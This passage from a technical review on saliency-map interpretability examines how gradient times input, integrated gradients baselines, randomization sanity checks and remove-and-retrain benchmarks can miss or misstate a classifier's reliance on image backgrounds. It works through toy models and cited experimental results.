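They also report that, in preliminary experiments, LRP rules that leave out negative evidence did not make classifiers resistant to background bias. This fits the argument, although those rules also differ from ε-LRP in other ways. The same reasoning applies when someone only inspects maps, because a clean map for the winning class doesn't show whether the background lowered the scores of the other classes.

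A single-logit map can also err the other way by crediting a feature that adds the same amount to every logit, as Shrikumar and colleagues pointed out. Adding 4B to both logits in the example changes no probability, but it lowers the foreground share in the map of the "bird" logit from 100% to 38%. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that adding any one function of the image to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without changing the predictions. They conclude that a single logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) adds that two training runs could unintentionally produce networks that differ by such a function.

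Maps of differences avoid this problem too. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses the difference between the logits of a target class and a chosen alternative to measure the importance of learned concepts instead of pixels. With many classes, a map of the winning class's probability combines all the comparisons. If pₖ is the probability of class k, zₖ is its logit and c is the winning class, the derivative is

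∂p_c/∂xᵢ = p_c · Σₖ pₖ (∂z_c/∂xᵢ − ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ)

which compares the winner with every other class and gives the most weight to the likeliest rivals. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) considers this weighted contrast the main advantage of starting the backward pass from the probability. But a weighted sum can also hide things. If the background favours the winner over one rival and counts against it in comparison with another, the two effects may cancel. Separate maps against each of the leading rivals don't have this weakness.

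Smilkov and colleagues displayed differences between two classes' gradient maps, but they scaled each map to run from 0 to 1 before subtracting, which discards the maps' relative sizes. To show what separates the classes, one has to subtract the maps before scaling.

This mechanism arises when a classifier must choose one of several diagnoses, as in the ISNet experiments on distinguishing normal lungs, pneumonia and COVID-19. Chest X-ray classifiers that test for each finding separately aren't affected, because each decision depends only on that finding's logit and threshold.

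### Cancellation and clipping

A background can also receive large attributions that vanish before anyone sees them. Let the background pixel have a red value R and a green value G, and let

f = 2F + 5R − 5G

When F = 1 and R = G = 0.8, the attributions are 2 for the object, +4 for red and −4 for green. Adding the channels with their signs, which Grabska-Barwińska describes as common practice, gives the background a total of zero. The logit is 2, but removing the green would raise it to 6 and removing the red would lower it to −2. Adding absolute values instead gives the background 8 out of 10, so the foreground share is 20%.

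Taking the absolute value after summing the channels, as Sturmfels and colleagues do in their plots, still gives zero for this background because the channels have already cancelled. A foreground share calculated from such a map would be 100%.

The attributions of neighbouring pixels can cancel in the same way. A unit that detects vertical edges might give positive weights to the pixels on its left and negative weights to those on its right. Over an evenly lit wall, its positive and negative attributions add up to zero. Merging neighbouring pixels before taking absolute values, for example by blurring or shrinking the map, will then remove the wall from the map.

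In the bird and bat example, the map of the "bat" logit gives the background −3.2, so a researcher who checked both classes could find the problem. But if the software displays only positive attributions, the background is blank in that map too.

Rounding also clips small attributions. An ordinary greyscale picture has 256 levels, so any attribution below about 0.2% of the maximum becomes black. If the 40,000 faint background pixels in the earlier scaling example had attributions of 0.001 instead of 0.01, an uncapped map would not show them, although they would still make up 29% of the total.

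### What the bias remainder reveals

In networks with biases, the attributions and the logit can differ by a remainder, which the map leaves out. Comparing the two is a cheap check, and it catches some of these cases:

| Mechanism | Logit | Sum of attributions | Remainder | Effect of a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark pixels | 8 | 3 | 5 | White: the logit falls to 3 |
| Saturation | 6 | 2 | 4 | Black: the logit falls to 2 |
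| Gating | 1 | 1 | 0 | Black: the logit falls to 0 |
| Another class | 2 | 2 | 0 | Black: "bat" wins |
| Cancellation | 2 | 2 | 0 | Red: the logit rises to 6 |

In the dark-pixel and saturation models, the remainder equals the background's missing contribution. Srinivas and Fleuret make the same point about the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2, the constant outside the ReLU is credited with the entire output of 1.

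The remainder is zero for gating and for a background that acts on another class, so checking it would wrongly reassure a researcher in both cases. It is also an unreliable test for dark pixels, because other constants can cancel it. Subtracting 5 from the first model gives f = 3F − 5B. At F = 1 and B = 0, the logit and the sum of attributions are both 3, so the remainder is zero, yet a white background still lowers the logit by 5. The remainder can also be large when the model doesn't depend on the background, as in f = 3F + 5, where it is 5. A large remainder is a reason to investigate, but its size is weak evidence about the background.

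A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so the contributions of each filter's bias form a picture, and the remainder can be mapped too. Srinivas and Fleuret add these pictures to the gradient times input map and call the result *FullGrad*. It could show a saturated background that gradient times input leaves blank. But they take absolute values and rescale each picture to run from 0 to 1 before adding, so the combined map no longer adds up to the logit. When Grabska-Barwińska mapped a photograph of a gazelle with the network VGG-16, the bias picture from the last convolutional layer was also strongest around the edges of the image, which she considers an artefact. FullGrad may therefore overstate the background's contribution as well as understate it.

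### Do integrated gradients or other baselines solve the problem?

One could reply that researchers should use integrated gradients, which was designed to handle saturation, or choose a better baseline than black. The table gives the foreground share under integrated gradients for the first three models on the same images. The "farthest value" baseline sets each pixel to black or white, whichever is farther from its current value. The last row averages the attributions over baselines in which both pixels have random brightness.

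| Baseline | Dark pixels | Saturation | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Middle grey | 38% | 100% | 100% |
| White | 0% | Map is blank | Map is blank |
| Farthest value | 38% | 33% | 100% |
| Random, averaged | 38% | 50% | 97% |

Integrated gradients with a black baseline solves the saturation case, because the path from black passes through the range where B still matters. A middle-grey baseline doesn't, because the background's effect has already levelled off at the start of the path. No baseline in the table helps much with gating. Even among the random baselines, only about one in twenty starts with a background dark enough to close the gate. If the background affects only another class, no baseline can make it appear in the map of the winning logit.

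Sturmfels and colleagues pointed out that integrated gradients with a baseline of one constant colour gives nothing to pixels of that colour, so a black baseline left the black parts of a killer whale blank. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues more generally that a map with a zero baseline does not separate a feature's importance to the model from its difference from zero.

A black baseline makes integrated gradients more stable. Kindermans and colleagues found that integrated gradients gave the same maps for both versions of their digit network when the baseline was black, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, but not when it was zeros. But in the dark-pixel model, a stable map gives the background zero every time. The stability also failed when they shifted the pixel values by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant and again adjusted the biases to compensate.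 The pattern then appeared in the maps for every integrated gradients baseline they tried.

Sturmfels and colleagues describe several alternatives, each with a drawback of its own:

- The farthest-value baseline has no blind colour, but it contains a lot of information about the original image, so it doesn't represent missing input.
- A blurred copy of the image favours fine detail, because pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change when blurred. This is a serious drawback for backgrounds, since a clear sky or an out-of-focus lawn looks much like its own blurred copy.
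- A random image can happen to match the original at some pixels, which then receive almost nothing. Averaging over many random images reduces this problem.
- Averaging over training images, a method called *expected gradients*, avoids inventing an artificial baseline but needs more samples to converge.

Averaging doesn't always remove the blind colour, though. In a linear model, the averaged attribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), where mᵢ is the average value of pixel i among the baselines. A pixel at that average gets zero because the attributions from brighter and darker baselines cancel. In the dark-pixel model with uniformly random baselines, the map would therefore be blank over a middle-grey background, although making the background white would lower the logit by 2.5 and making it black would raise it by 2.5.

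Experiments haven't settled which baseline is best. Sturmfels and colleagues ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified photographs by attribution, removed the highest-ranked ones and measured how far the logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when they removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline's score depends partly on whether it matches the method of removal. When they instead removed a box around the centre of the attributions, all the baselines did only slightly better than random noise, and they didn't name a best one.

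Later work still finds that the choice of baseline has large effects. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored integrated gradients on 500 photographs with DiffID, a faithfulness measure where higher is better. The method scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with an average-colour baseline and 0.304 with a blurred one. The paper's own method, which follows a different path from baseline to image, varied only between 0.314 and 0.345. So the sensitivity can be reduced, but a steady average score doesn't mean that the method finds a gating background. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) still describes black baselines as blind in dark regions and proposes averaging over random ones. *FRInGe* (2026) lists similar attempts and notes that different baselines can produce qualitatively different explanations.

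There is also a mathematical limit on what any saliency map can show. A linear function of D pixels has D weights and a constant, but a saliency map has only D numbers. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that for functions made of many linear pieces, such as ordinary ReLU networks, no saliency map can in general both account for the output and depend only on the linear piece that contains the image. Integrated gradients lacks the second property. In their example, the output rises by 3 per unit of x₁ and 1 per unit of x₂ when both are above 1, and by 1 per unit of x₁ and 3 per unit of x₂ when both are at or below 1. If x₁ is the background and x₂ the object, integrated gradients from zero gives the object 58% of the attribution at (1.5, 1.5) but 38% at (4, 4), although the output is three times as sensitive to the background as to the object at both points.

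A baseline with the same foreground but a different background does reveal the background's effect in all three models in the table. If the image is (F, B) and the baseline is (F, B′), every foreground pixel has the same value in both and gets zero attribution. By completeness, the background attributions then add up to f(F, B) − f(F, B′). With a black B′, the background in the gating model gets an attribution of 1, which is the whole logit. For a background that acts on another class, the same calculation works on the difference between the logits. But the total is just the change in output when B′ replaces B, which anyone can measure by running the classifier on the two images, without computing a gradient.

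## What do checks with randomized networks show about these maps?

A map that is blank over the background usually shows the object clearly, which can also mislead. People who present an object-shaped map as evidence assume that training produced the shape. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested this assumption with *randomization checks*, which compare a trained network's map with the map from a network that has random weights or was trained on random labels. If the two maps look much the same, the shape doesn't come from what the trained network learned.

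### Random weights and random labels

The first check replaces a network's weights with random numbers. In the cascading version, Adebayo and colleagues started at the top layer, which produces the logits, and worked down until they had randomized every layer, computing a new map at each stage. In the independent version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained. For photographs, they used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and randomized it in 17 blocks, including its biases and batch normalization values. They also tested small networks trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

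The second check uses networks trained on random labels. The researchers shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST training images, then trained networks until they predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of those images. A network can only do this by memorizing, and on new images these networks did no better than chance. The researchers then compared maps from these networks with maps from networks trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

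"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared maps with four scores. Two are *Spearman rank correlations*, one computed with signed attributions and the other with absolute values. Spearman rank correlation measures how well two maps agree on the order of the pixels, from most to least attribution. It is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated orders. The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares two maps patch by patch, and HOG compares the directions of the edges in them.

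They also checked how unrelated pictures score by comparing the gradient times input maps for 50 photographs with random noise. All four average scores were within 0.003 of zero. A clearly positive score therefore means that two maps share something, but that may only be the input image.

### What happened to the maps

One test photograph showed a junco, a small bird. The bird remained recognisable in the gradient times input map after the team had randomized several blocks of Inception v3. The absolute rank correlation with the original map stayed high, as did the SSIM and HOG scores, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the team randomized the top layers. Randomizing single layers also left the structure of the image visible.

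The small networks gave a similar result when trained on shuffled labels. Many attributions changed sign, but the digit was still clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one. They found similar effects on Fashion MNIST.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain input gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
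| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Gradient times input | Object stays visible, signs change | Digit stays visible, signs change |
| Guided Backprop | Almost no change | Some change, digit still highlighted |

Guided Backprop, a variant of the input gradient that sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, did worst. In one example, an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones, its map for a network with completely random weights was virtually indistinguishable from its map for the trained network.

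Gupta and Arora (2019) repeated both checks for gradient times input in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. The map showed the structure of a bird whichever layer they randomized in VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier. It still showed a 3 when they used a network trained on shuffled MNIST labels.

### Why the image dominates the product

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the image, and randomizing the network changes only the gradient. To isolate the image's effect, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with two different sets of random numbers and multiplied the image by each. The image's structure dominated both products, especially when many of its pixels were zero.

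A short calculation shows why. Suppose the gradient at each pixel is a random number uᵢ, equally likely to be positive or negative, with the same average size s everywhere. The average absolute attribution of pixel i is then

E|xᵢuᵢ| = s · |xᵢ|

so the absolute map is a noisy copy of the image. The signs come entirely from the random numbers. This is the pattern that the experiments found, with similar absolute maps and unrelated signed ones.

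The extreme case is an image whose background pixels are all exactly zero. If a digit fills 20% of such an image and pixels are ranked by absolute value, two maps made from unrelated random gradients have a rank correlation of about 0.98, because the background pixels tie for last place in both. If pixels are ranked by signed value, the correlation is about 0, because the background pixels rank in the middle and the digit's pixels fall above or below them at random.

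The foreground share has the same weakness. For this digit, it is 100% for any gradient that is nonzero somewhere on the digit. The share can also be high when the background is dark but not black. If an object fills 20% of the image with pixel values of 0.8, and the background's values are 0.1, random gradients give the object about 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or 67%, of the absolute attribution. The object's size and the pixel values produce this share without any classifier, though a reader might find it impressive for a fifth of the image.

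Measurements on both images and text support this explanation. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the difference between the image and the baseline. They randomized an Inception network from the top down, ten times per layer. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was about half as high as with it. The signed rank correlation was close to zero in both cases. The main results come from a single image, but an average over ten images looked similar.

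The multiplication did no comparable harm when Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested BERT, a language model, on film reviews. Maps made with and without it both became dissimilar to the originals after randomization. BERT represents each word by a long list of numbers with no visible structure, and the researchers added up the attributions within each word, so positive and negative values could cancel. The problem therefore depends on the structure of the inputs as well as the formula. For images, the researchers recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication.

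The effect is weaker in photographs than in digits because photographs have few pixels at exactly zero. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compared maps from trained and randomized copies of three networks on 565 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the absolute rank correlation, followed by the HOG score.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain input gradient | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
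| Grad-CAM | −0.01 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.07 | Not given |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 / 0.35 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.36 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.22 / 0.34 | 0.22 / 0.35 | Not given |
| ε-LRP | 0.34 / 0.46 | 0.25 / 0.39 | 0.17 / 0.30 |

The experiment didn't include gradient times input. But on VGG-16, a ReLU network, ε-LRP reduces to it if ε is negligible, and ε-LRP on VGG-16 has the highest rank correlation in the table. The three methods that multiply by the input, or by its difference from a baseline, all kept more of the original map than the plain gradient or Grad-CAM did. Still, correlations of 0.2 to 0.3 are far from 1, so in photographs the ranking of pixels depends mostly on the weights. In the last two networks, some of the remaining similarity may also come from the normalization layers, which kept their trained values.

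### How one untrained layer finds edges

The image also influences the gradient itself. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a very small convolutional network, which slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. Away from the border, nine filter positions cover each pixel. The derivative at the pixel is

∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ · wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1

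where w is the filter and a is 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. Over an even surface, all nine ReLUs are in the same state, so the derivative is the same from pixel to pixel. At an edge, some are on and others off, so the derivative changes.

A single row of pixels is enough to see the effect. Take a filter with the arbitrary weights 1, −2 and 1.5, and slide it over a row that goes from dark to bright and continues evenly at both ends:

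| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 2.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At pixel 5, the filter gives 0.2 − 2 + 1.5 = −0.3, so that ReLU is off, while all the others are on. The inactive unit changes the derivatives at pixels 4, 5 and 6, which marks the edge. Multiplying by brightness makes the bright side five times as strong as the dark side, even away from the edge. If the bright side is an object, the map shows a filled shape with a sharp outline, even though the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but their derivation covers only one layer.

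They also compared saliency maps with the output of an *edge detector*, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier and usually without any training. For three photographs, the edge detector's output closely resembled some of the maps and also highlighted features that seemed relevant to the class. By SSIM, the closest matches were Guided Backprop and its variants, so the comparison is stronger evidence against those methods than against gradient times input.

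Photographers often focus on the subject and leave the background blurred. In such a photo of a bird, an edge detector will outline the bird and leave the blurred leaves dark. Someone who expects a classifier to look at the bird could easily mistake the edge detector's output for confirmation.

### Would a correct map have changed?

The checks are based on the assumption that a good map should change when the network does. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that whether it should change depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network has to use the digit, and a random network may also respond mainly to it. Similar maps for the two networks could then both be correct. They suspect that ImageNet has the same problem, because its photographs often show one centred object.

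The objection is particularly strong for shuffled labels. To memorize a random label for each MNIST image, a network must distinguish the images, which differ only in their digits. So a map that highlights the digit may correctly show where the network gets its information, even though the network has learned nothing general about digits.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's:

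- They erased the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise which images had lost it.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy.
- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the one from a chosen group of classes. It reached about 77% accuracy.

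In all three tasks, Guided Backprop gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks, although it had failed the original check. In the last two tasks, the trained networks' Guided Backprop and plain input gradient maps both highlighted the relevant item. The irrelevant photograph in each pair is a kind of background, so these results show that gradient maps can sometimes pick out what a network uses. However, the evidence is a few example maps without similarity scores.

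The study didn't test gradient times input, and its defence of Guided Backprop doesn't necessarily apply to that method. When a network detects a missing lower half, much of the evidence is in the black area where strokes should be. If the software stores black as zero, gradient times input assigns that area zero, whatever the network has learned. The objection also doesn't apply to the experiment with random numbers, which involves no network that could be using the object.

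### Partial randomization and misleading scores

A second group of objections concerns how the checks work. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that randomizing a network from the top down leaves the lower layers as trained until the last stages. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, the logit can't respond to it either, whatever the weights above them, so a correct map should leave the pixel blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized.

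They also prove that random upper layers tend to preserve strong signals. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed the same random layer, and every activation in the first group is at least five times as large as any in the second. Their formula then gives a chance of at most about 6% that the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution to a unit in that layer. Regions that strongly activate the trained lower layers will therefore usually still dominate the map after the upper layers are randomized.

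In one experiment, Binder and colleagues kept the lower part of VGG-16 as trained, randomized everything above it and computed LRP maps. The outlines of a fish, a hat and a golf flag stayed visible, while a lake's surface and grass stayed faint. They don't blame the maps for this, because the lower layers respond only weakly to smooth surfaces. The result also weakens the maps as evidence that a classifier ignores the background. If grass is faint even when the upper layers are random, its faintness doesn't show that training taught the classifier to ignore it. Grass with more texture, or a different background, might activate the lower layers much more.

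Some architectures, such as ResNets, keep even more of the original network because their *skip connections* carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the top of ResNet-34, the new logits still correlated strongly with the old ones. The map barely changed, which was reasonable because the network's output hadn't changed much.

*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of plant disease, randomized a classifier of apple leaves from the top down and compared its SmoothGrad maps on 40 images. The rank correlation with the original maps was still 0.75 after randomizing the final classification layer and 0.81 after the next block, but it fell to 0.32 after the next few blocks and then stayed between 0.20 and 0.26. The paper concludes that low-level image structure determines much of the map, independently of what the classifier learned. But if image structure alone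 had produced the early similarity, randomizing more blocks wouldn't have removed it. The trained lower layers seem a better explanation.

The similarity scores cause trouble of their own. Part of SSIM is the term

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is about zero and so is the whole term. A method that outputs pure noise therefore gets an almost perfect score for "changing" when the weights change. Gradients in deep ReLU networks fluctuate much like noise, so the plain gradient may owe part of its good results to this. The same may be true of the lower SSIM that Kokhlikyan and colleagues found without the multiplication.

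Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backprop did worse than gradient times input when they randomized weights, but clearly better when they blurred the highest-scoring regions of photographs and measured how far the prediction fell. They conclude that a randomization check can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but can't rank the methods that pass.

More recent papers show how much the choice of score matters:

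- *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and tested SplitLRP, a relative of LRP. The rank correlation and the HOG score stayed near 1, but SSIM fell to about 0.5.
- *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared its network's built-in maps before and after full randomization. Their *cosine similarity*, another common measure, was 0.96. But the rank correlation between image patches was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 11%, where chance would give 10%.

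In the second case, a researcher who reported only the cosine would conclude that the maps hadn't changed, and one who reported only the overlap would conclude that they had nothing in common. The cosine is high for any two smooth maps without negative values, so we can learn little from it about where either map is strongest.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather models, uses a design that can separate some of these possibilities. It compares the trained and randomized models' maps with each other and with the input. If both maps resemble the input about as much as they resemble each other, the input is the likely source of the similarity. The same comparison would suit gradient times input maps, which may look alike because the formula multiplies the gradient by the image.

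### Repaired versions of the check

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix these problems in two ways. Their *smooth* version randomizes from the bottom layer up, and it averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of an image before comparing networks, which removes some of the noise that improves a method's score under SSIM. Averaging worsened the scores of gradient-based methods the most, which supports the claim that noise had improved them. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

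Their *efficient* version avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's attributions into bins, calculates the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram and reports

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

Entropy is higher when the values spread more evenly over the bins. A completely randomized network should give a less orderly map, so a positive score counts as good. The comparison covered ten methods, including gradient times input, on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was best on all four. Guided Backprop now ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which reverses the original recommendation.

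Each version of the check also received a reliability score from 0 to 1. A reliable check should give stable results under slight disturbances and react to severe ones. The original check scored between 0.52 and 0.69, the smooth version between 0.53 and 0.69, and the efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74. The two newer versions are more reliable than the original in most settings, but only slightly.

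The efficient version also doesn't measure where values appear in the map, which matters most for claims about the background. Its entropy comes from a histogram, which only counts how many pixels have each value, so shuffling all the pixels would leave the entropy the same. The score can therefore rise after randomization while the map still shows the object as clearly as before.

Hedström and colleagues report that every method they tested changed to some degree when they randomized the network, so all the methods pass the yes-or-no check that Binder and colleagues recommend. This is consistent with the earlier finding about the bird, because the signs, fine detail and distribution of values in a gradient times input map can change while the map still outlines the same object.

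### Letting the classes compete for pixels

Gupta and Arora changed the method instead of the check. They noticed that many pixels receive positive attribution for several classes, which suggests that those attributions depend more on the image than on any one decision. Their method, *competitive gradient times input*, keeps a pixel in the predicted class's map only if its attribution for that class is positive and higher than for every other class, or negative and lower than for every other class. It sets all other pixels to zero.

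This competition between classes makes the map of a random network nearly blank. With k classes and random gradients, each class is equally likely to have the highest attribution at a pixel. Gupta and Arora put the chance of keeping a pixel at 1/k, but it is about 2/k when pixels where the class has the lowest, negative attribution are also counted. For a greyscale image of 50,176 pixels and 1,000 classes, about 100 pixels remain.

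A trained network's map doesn't vanish in the same way because its gradient isn't random relative to the image. Completeness, which they found holds roughly on VGG-19 despite its biases, means that a large logit requires large attributions. They report that the predicted class often has a logit two or four times as high as the others, so it tends to win more pixels. They support this with a simplified model and simulations.

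The new maps passed both checks. On VGG-19, the bird disappeared from the map as soon as Gupta and Arora randomized any layer, and on MNIST, the 3 disappeared from the map of the network trained on shuffled labels. A similar competition between LRP maps removed much of the bird, but not all. These are visual results on a few images, and Gupta and Arora didn't measure whether the network used the pixels left in the maps.

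Competition can even make a map less accurate about the background. Take a linear classifier with three classes and the following attributions:

| Pixel | Cow | Camel | Sheep |
|---|---|---|---|
| First object pixel | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Second object pixel | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Background pixel | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Logit | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The classifier predicts "cow". In the ordinary map of the cow logit, the object accounts for 3 out of 5, a foreground share of 60%. Competition assigns the background pixel to "sheep" and removes it from the map, so the share rises to 100%. But painting the background black lowers the cow logit to 3 and leaves the camel logit at 4, so the prediction changes to "camel". The choice of cow over camel therefore depended on the background, but competition removed the background from the map because of "sheep", whose logit was never close to the highest.

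Competition also fails to reveal a background that affects only another class's score. In the earlier bird and bat example, the background's attribution for "bird" was zero, and competition leaves it at zero. The method is a poor fit for X-ray classifiers that test for several findings separately, since one region can be good evidence for two findings at once.

### What a failure or a pass means for the background

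When a map outlines the object for both trained and untrained networks, the outline can't be used to tell a classifier that ignores the background from one that relies on it. For example, an untrained network on MNIST has random weights connecting both the black background pixels and the digit's pixels to the logits, so turning the background white will generally change the output. But if black is stored as zero, the foreground share of its gradient times input map is still 100%, because the product is zero at every black pixel regardless of the weights.

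Photographs are a less extreme case, and the failure there makes an object-shaped map weak evidence, though not worthless. How weak depends on the image, because almost any weights will produce such a map for a bright, sharp object on a dark, smooth background, but not for a dull object in a bright, detailed scene. The 67% share from random gradients in the earlier example gives a baseline for judging such a map. If the trained network's share is 70%, training can't account for much of it.

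Binder and colleagues cite a note by Sundararajan and Taly, which found that integrated gradients passes the cascading check if one compares signed attributions instead of absolute ones. The signed results for gradient times input are similar. A signed map may therefore contain information about whether a pixel raises or lowers the logit. But claims about the background usually rest on where the attribution lies, and the foreground share adds up absolute values, so it discards the signs, which were the part of the map that changed most clearly when the network was randomized.

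*Playing the Network Backward* compared both the maps and how the backward calculation distributes weight over the paths through a network. After randomization, these distributions differed strongly even where the maps stayed similar. Across individual photographs, the change in the paths was almost unrelated to the change in the map, with correlations between −0.19 and 0.19. The calculation clearly depends on the network's weights, but much of that dependence can disappear when the result is reduced to one score per pixel. The paper adds that this dependence doesn't make such a map suitable for finding faults in a model.

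Passing a randomization check shows very little about faithfulness. A program that used a network's weights only to seed a random number generator would pass, since any new weights would give a completely different picture. The small models with saturated and gated backgrounds would also pass, in the sense that different weights would give them different maps, but their maps are still blank over backgrounds that matter. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the weight check under "fidelity", which could suggest that the check shows more than it does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes both checks as necessary but not sufficient, and notes that a method can pass them and still be uninformative in use.

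A failed check also has limits as evidence, because it concerns the method rather than the particular classifier. A network can ignore the background even when the shape of its map comes mostly from the photograph.

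## Do large input gradients mark the features a model uses?

Randomization checks suggest that much of the shape in a gradient times input map comes from the image. Only the gradient depends on the network, so the map can show what the network uses only if the gradient does. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) state the assumption behind this use of gradients, which is that pixels with larger absolute gradients matter more to the prediction. They and others have tested this assumption by retraining networks on partly erased images and by building images in which the useful region is known.

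### Removing pixels and retraining

If a network's accuracy falls when a map's highest-ranked pixels are erased, that alone doesn't show that the network relied on those pixels. It may fail simply because it has never seen images with erased pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, and the first network had failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

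Their test, *remove-and-retrain* or ROAR, therefore trains new networks:

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked share of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A lower final accuracy counts as a better map, since the map found the pixels that other pixels couldn't replace. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and compared the maps with two rankings that ignore the network, one random and one from an edge detector. With 90% of the pixels removed from ImageNet, the results were:

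| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Input gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |

Removing the pixels with the highest gradients did less damage than removing pixels at random. However, this ranking used signed values, so pixels with strongly negative derivatives came last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values, which ranks pixels by absolute size, the gradient did slightly better than random. The squared ranking is the fairer comparison for a foreground share, which also uses absolute values, but its result is still poor.

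Averaging over noisy copies of the image helped only in some forms. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages signed gradients, did worse than a single gradient. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each copy's gradient before averaging, did far better than anything else in the table. Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image, but they left explaining its success to future work.

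*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) offers a partial explanation. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a network can learn to fill in scattered holes but not one large hole. Song, Cha and Seo removed a random half of each image in a set of bird photographs and retrained networks on the altered images. Accuracy was 71.0% when they removed scattered pixels and 28.2% when they removed a single rectangle. Neither kind of removal used any information about a network.

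Blurring the maps of several methods, including gradient times input, improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add information about the network. ROAD, a variant that changes how the pixels are removed, had the same bias, and blurring improved its scores in 78 of 81 comparisons. A good score on either test may therefore reflect compact regions in the map as well as faithfulness.

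### Comparing the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels

ROAR checks only whether the top-ranked pixels matter. The assumption that Shah and colleagues wanted to test also requires them to matter more than the bottom-ranked ones, so they keep a share k of the pixels, set the rest to zero, and compare two retrained networks:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k kept − accuracy with the bottom k kept

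A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients are more useful for classification than those with the largest.

For standard ResNets, DiffROAR was negative on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, whenever fewer than 40% of the pixels were kept. For simpler networks without convolutions, the score was positive on photographs of house numbers and about the same as for random rankings on Fashion MNIST.

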